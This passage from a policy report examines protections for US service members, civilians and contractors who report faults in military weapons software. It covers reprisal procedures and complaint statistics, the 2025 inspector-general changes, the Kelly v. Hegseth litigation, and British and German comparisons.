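A service member has one year to complain after learning of the action against them. After that, the inspector general may still investigate but doesn't have to. The investigator must come from outside the immediate chain of command of both the service member and the accused officer, or from at least one level above both of their organizations. Under the second option, the investigator may work for the accused officer's superior. As a safeguard, the Pentagon's inspector general must approve the results of every investigation within the department.

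An investigation has no deadline, but every 180 days until it ends, the inspector general must tell the member how far it has progressed and how much longer it should take. After receiving the report, the secretary of the military department has 30 days to decide whether to discipline anyone or correct the harm. If the inspector general has found a reprisal, the secretary must order the member's record corrected. A correction board can consider the case and has 180 days to make a final decision. A member who is still dissatisfied can take the case to the Secretary of Defense, who has 90 days to decide.

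The act doesn't let a service member seek damages in court from the officer responsible for the punishment, and federal courts have refused to infer such a right. Correcting the member's record can restore rank and lost pay, but it can't easily make up for two years in which the member would have commanded a company.

Retaliation can also be a crime. *Title 10, §932* of the U.S. Code makes it an offense for anyone subject to military law to wrongfully take or threaten an adverse personnel action with the intent to retaliate for a protected communication or to discourage one. The maximum sentence includes three years' confinement. Prosecutors must prove the intent beyond reasonable doubt, so the law will seldom help when the accused has another plausible reason for the action.

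### Why is refusing riskier than reporting?

The act protects communications and testimony but not a refusal to obey. If the operator tells the colonel that the software is unsafe and then declines to launch, the colonel may not punish the operator for the warning but can seek a court-martial for the refusal. The operator would have to argue in defence that the order was unlawful, and a doubtful error rate rarely makes an order unlawful.

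A warning and a refusal are hard to separate when they happen within a minute of each other. Investigators would have to ask whether the colonel would have punished an operator who refused without giving a warning, and the answer is usually yes. The act also lets a commander consult superiors, an inspector general or senior military lawyers about misconduct connected with a report, and the commander can cite that consultation as a defence against a claim of starting a retaliatory investigation.

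Most of the Pentagon's civilian employees also have more protection than service members when they refuse an order. Since 2017, federal law has protected civilians who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. A civilian engineer could therefore refuse an order to sign a false test result and claim whistleblower protection, while a captain who refused the same order would have to rely on the order being illegal.

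### Civilians, contractors and classified programmes

| Who | Main protection | Where they take a reprisal complaint | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service members | Section 1034 of title 10 | An inspector general | Correction board, then the Secretary of Defense |
| Most civilian staff | Section 2302 of title 5 | Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency | Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court |
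| Contractors' employees | Section 4701 of title 10 | The Pentagon's inspector general, within three years | A lawsuit in federal court, with a jury if either side wants one |
| Staff of intelligence agencies | Section 3234 of title 50 and a 2012 presidential directive | Usually their agency's inspector general | A panel of inspectors general can review the case |

An engineer at the company that makes the munition could report the harvester problem to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress. If the company dismissed the engineer for reporting it, the Pentagon could order the company to reinstate and compensate the engineer. If 210 days passed without a decision, the engineer could sue. These protections are stronger than those for the soldier flying the munition, but the engineer could be without a salary during the wait.

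Most civilian employees may also talk to the press about wrongdoing if the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release. The system that protects them has had problems too. The President dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, and the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum for much of that year.

Secrecy limits everyone's options for reporting concerns. Section 1034 doesn't protect unlawful communications, so an operator who emailed the target library to a congressional staffer who has no clearance could face prosecution. Intelligence staff can take urgent classified concerns to the intelligence committees through a separate channel. They also risk losing their security clearances, which can end a career without a formal dismissal. Other rules forbid officials to withdraw a clearance in reprisal, but the motive can be hard to prove.

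The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* describes a reprisal complaint over a security clearance decision, brought by someone who had made disclosures about unidentified aerial objects. The inspector general concluded that the disclosures had not driven the decision and did not substantiate the complaint. But internal messages from 2022 showed clearance staff asking what counted as whistleblowing, and staff who don't recognize a protected report will find it hard to avoid punishing someone for making one.

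### How often do complaints succeed?

People who object are rarely protected. Over the past decade, the Pentagon's inspectors general have typically received well over a thousand reprisal complaints a year from troops, civilians and contractors. They closed most of them without a full investigation and substantiated a few dozen a year. Judging by these rough figures, only a few complaints in every hundred succeed.

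The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly criticized the delays. In 2012 it reported that military reprisal cases closed since late 2005 had averaged 451 days. Investigations closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 averaged 526 days. In about half of the late investigations from 2013, the Pentagon's inspector general had not sent the notice that the law requires. By 2019 the GAO found some improvement, but about 85 percent of the inspector general's investigations of reprisals and of senior officials still missed their deadlines. In 2012 the GAO had also found that the inspector general lacked reliable data on whether commanders acted on substantiated complaints.

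A case with a 526-day investigation could take 856 days in total, or about two years and four months, which is longer than many officers stay in one post. The later stages account for the other 330 days: 30 to send the report, 30 for the secretary's decision, 180 for the correction board and 90 for the Secretary of Defense.

A low success rate can mean that most complaints are weak. Soldiers may mistake a deserved bad evaluation for a reprisal, and some may complain to delay a punishment. A low rate can also mean that investigators miss real reprisals, because a commander who wants to punish someone can nearly always find a late report or a missed inspection to cite as the reason.

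The published rate does not show which of these explanations is right. Suppose investigators substantiate 20 of 1,000 complaints, a rate of 2 percent, and all 20 findings are correct. If 25 of the complaints involved real reprisals, the system catches 80 percent of them. If 200 did, it catches 10 percent. To find out, an independent investigator with the power to interview witnesses would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the dismissed complaints. Comparing the later careers of complainants with those of similar colleagues who did not complain would also help.

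### What changed in 2025?

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He wanted lawyers who would not act as "roadblocks" to the President's orders, and some commanders do complain that military lawyers are too cautious. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but dismissing the most senior ones may discourage those below them from giving it. A captain advising a brigade on a doubtful search area might find it safer to say "no legal objection" than to recommend waiting. No public evidence shows that the dismissals were reprisals for a protected communication, so section 1034 probably did not apply.

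The President had already dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general that January. Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) counts at least 17 such dismissals across the government. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

On 30 September, Hegseth told senior officers that the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". A memo then ordered the military departments to work with the inspector general on several changes, which Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) lists:

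- An evaluation within seven days must establish whether a complaint is credible enough to investigate.
- The complainant, the accused and the accused's commander must get an update every 14 days.
- The departments need procedures to "identify and manage" people who submit several complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or without credible evidence.

The departments were also told to explore using AI to meet the seven-day limit. Task & Purpose (2025) reports that the memos gave only hints of how this would work, such as using AI to "classify and route complaints".

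The problem behind this is real, because if an investigation takes 526 days, an innocent officer may spend that long under suspicion and perhaps miss a promotion. According to Air University's *Hegseth Says Promotions Retention to Be Based on Meritocracy Not Quotas*, Hegseth argued that honest mistakes should not define a career, and a related memo on discrimination complaints let officials withhold promotions only if an investigation suggested the complaint was likely to be substantiated. Frequent updates would also help complainants, who are otherwise entitled to one only every 180 days.

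Seven days is very little time to assess a complaint about a weapon, though. An inspector would have to find someone with the right clearance, get the video and ask an engineer what the match scores mean. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm* reports that inspectors must dismiss complaints they find not credible. If credibility depends on what an inspector can confirm in a week, complaints about software will be dismissed more often than complaints about a drunken officer.

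The rule on repeated complaints could also affect people who report in good faith. A conscientious operator might report the harvester problem after each of four updates, and each report might fail for lack of evidence because the manufacturer holds the logs. The memo can't remove the protection in section 1034, which applies even if someone has already disclosed the information. If a service's inspector general considers an allegation of reprisal too weak to investigate, the law requires that office to send it to the Pentagon's inspector general for review.

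News reports conflict on whether the memo ends anonymity for people who complain. An Associated Press article in the Daily Herald, *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog, advocates say that will silence complaints*, describes an order to identify everyone who complains, but Nextgov's list does not include it. Even without that order, updating the accused every two weeks could reveal who complained if the team is small. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* quoted experts who called the changes "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers". That language is stronger than the memo's text supports, but people deciding whether to report a fault will also have heard the speech.

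### The case of Senator Kelly

Mark Kelly, whose bill on human responsibility for weapons supplied part of the Senate's draft, is a retired Navy captain. On 18 November 2025, he and five other Democratic members of Congress published a video addressed to the armed forces. "Our laws are clear," Kelly said. "You can refuse illegal orders." This is correct under American law, and troops must refuse an order that is clearly illegal. But the video gave no example of an illegal order, so it didn't help a soldier judge whether a particular order was illegal.

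On 5 January 2026, Hegseth censured Kelly and started a process that could reduce the senator's retired rank and pension. The censure letter covered Kelly's public statements over about six months, including criticism of American attacks on boats allegedly carrying drugs. Hegseth wrote that these statements described lawful operations as illegal, advised troops to disobey lawful orders and undermined the chain of command. The letter also warned of possible prosecution if Kelly continued. In February, prosecutors tried to indict all six members over the video, but a grand jury refused.

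Kelly sued, and in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the punishment. The government's main arguments were that courts should stay out of military personnel decisions, that Kelly should first use the military's own appeals, and that the limits on soldiers' free speech also apply to retired officers, whom Congress has kept under military law.

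Judge Richard Leon rejected all three arguments. He wrote that courts do hear constitutional claims about personnel decisions. Kelly could skip the internal appeals because waiting would irreparably harm his free speech. Military boards also have no special competence in constitutional questions, and Hegseth, who had written the censure, would make the final decision. No court had extended the limits on active-duty speech to retirees, who live largely in civilian society. The judge added that a member of Congress needs particular freedom to criticize the military, and cited a brief by 41 retired officers reporting that veterans were already staying out of public debate for fear of punishment.

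Hegseth replied, "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain,'" and the government appealed, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment for call to resist* (2026). In April, 73 former military leaders and officials filed a brief supporting Kelly in the appeals court, according to *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), a page by States United, one of the groups representing them. At the hearing on 7 May, government lawyers maintained that Kelly was still subject to discipline despite having no commanding officer (States Newsroom, 2026). Most of the three judges seemed unconvinced, according to Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026). Judge Nina Pillard pointed out that the Naval Academy teaches the duty Kelly described. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* describes the hearing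 similarly. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* argues that the case fails on its facts because Kelly spoke only of illegal orders. This is convincing for the video, but the department's argument is somewhat stronger for the other statements, since calling a particular operation unlawful could lead a serving sailor to doubt a particular order. The department would still have to overcome the constitutional protection for political speech.

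The ruling does little to protect service members. Judge Leon accepted earlier decisions that the Constitution does not protect speech by active-duty service members that undermines the chain of command. In one of them, the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. An operator may therefore be prosecuted for urging the next crew not to launch a dangerous munition, although reporting it to an inspector general is protected.

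### Britain and Germany

British whistleblowing law protects civilian workers but excludes the armed forces. If the Ministry of Defence dismisses a civil servant for reporting a faulty target classifier, the civil servant can bring a claim in an employment tribunal, where compensation has no fixed upper limit. A corporal who operates the same classifier can't bring that claim but can make a service complaint about mistreatment, and the ministry has a policy against victimizing people who raise concerns.

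Parliament created an Armed Forces Commissioner in 2025, partly on the German model. The commissioner can investigate welfare problems and visit military sites without waiting for a formal complaint. During the debates, the House of Lords voted to give the commissioner an explicit whistleblowing role, but the House of Commons rejected the change. The commissioner could investigate the bullying of an operator who reported a fault, but it is less clear that the fault itself would count as a welfare problem.

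Germany has had a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces since the 1950s. The Bundestag elects the commissioner, whose constitutional duty is to protect soldiers' basic rights and help parliament oversee the military. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through superiors, and the law forbids punishing a soldier for doing so. The commissioner can demand files, question people and make unannounced visits, but can't give orders to the defense ministry, so the commissioner's influence comes mainly from reporting to parliament. The office doesn't process anonymous petitions, though it can keep a petitioner's name confidential.

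A 2023 German law on whistleblowers also covers soldiers. If someone suffers a disadvantage after a protected report and claims that the report was the reason, the employer must prove otherwise. This is much more generous than section 1034, but the law excludes information that concerns military security interests. A report on how a weapon selects targets would probably be excluded, so the soldier would have only the commissioner and the ordinary complaints system.

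### What does protection depend on?

A recipient outside the chain of command seems essential when the complaint concerns a commander. On 6 June 2024, after three complaints in five days that May, DoD OIG began investigating Major General Antonio Aguto, who had led the American command supporting Ukraine. Investigators later found that he had mishandled classified material. His subordinates could hardly have reported this to his own staff. British testimony that officers kept their suspicions about killings in Afghanistan from the military police also suggests that an outside recipient is needed.

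All three complaints about Aguto were anonymous, and his case is the best recent argument against banning such complaints, though one case can't show how many of them are sound. The German rule suggests that an outside office can work without anonymous complaints if soldiers trust it with their names, but that trust depends on who can open their files. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office found that some staff in American inspectors general's offices could see whistleblower records they didn't need to see.

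The burden of proof probably matters a great deal when a commander has mixed motives. Direct evidence of how much it matters is scarce, because the soldiers and civilians who complain differ in more than the burden of proof. Requiring commanders to justify a punishment that soon follows a report would take them some time, but they should have the reasons on file anyway.

The American act delays help for service members facing hardship until the inspector general has reached a preliminary finding of reprisal. Civilians can get help sooner, since the Office of Special Counsel can ask for a 45-day pause in a personnel action while it investigates. A similar pause for service members could keep an operator's evaluation from going to a promotion board until someone had looked at the complaint.

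The person accused should not make the final decision. Judge Leon let Kelly skip the internal appeals partly because they led back to Hegseth. The last appeal under section 1034 also goes to the Secretary of Defense, which works tolerably well when the dispute is with a colonel but badly when it is with the secretary.

Officials should also be careful about treating many complaints as a sign of trouble. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at American companies. Companies whose staff reported more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements later. This may not hold for armies, and the reason may be that well-run companies encourage more reports. Still, the finding gives some reason not to discourage an operator from reporting the same fault repeatedly.

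None of these measures protects an operator who aborts an attack and turns out to be wrong. Civil aviation has a partial answer, because the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A brigade's orders could similarly state that nobody will get a worse evaluation for suspending an attack in good faith, provided they log the reason.
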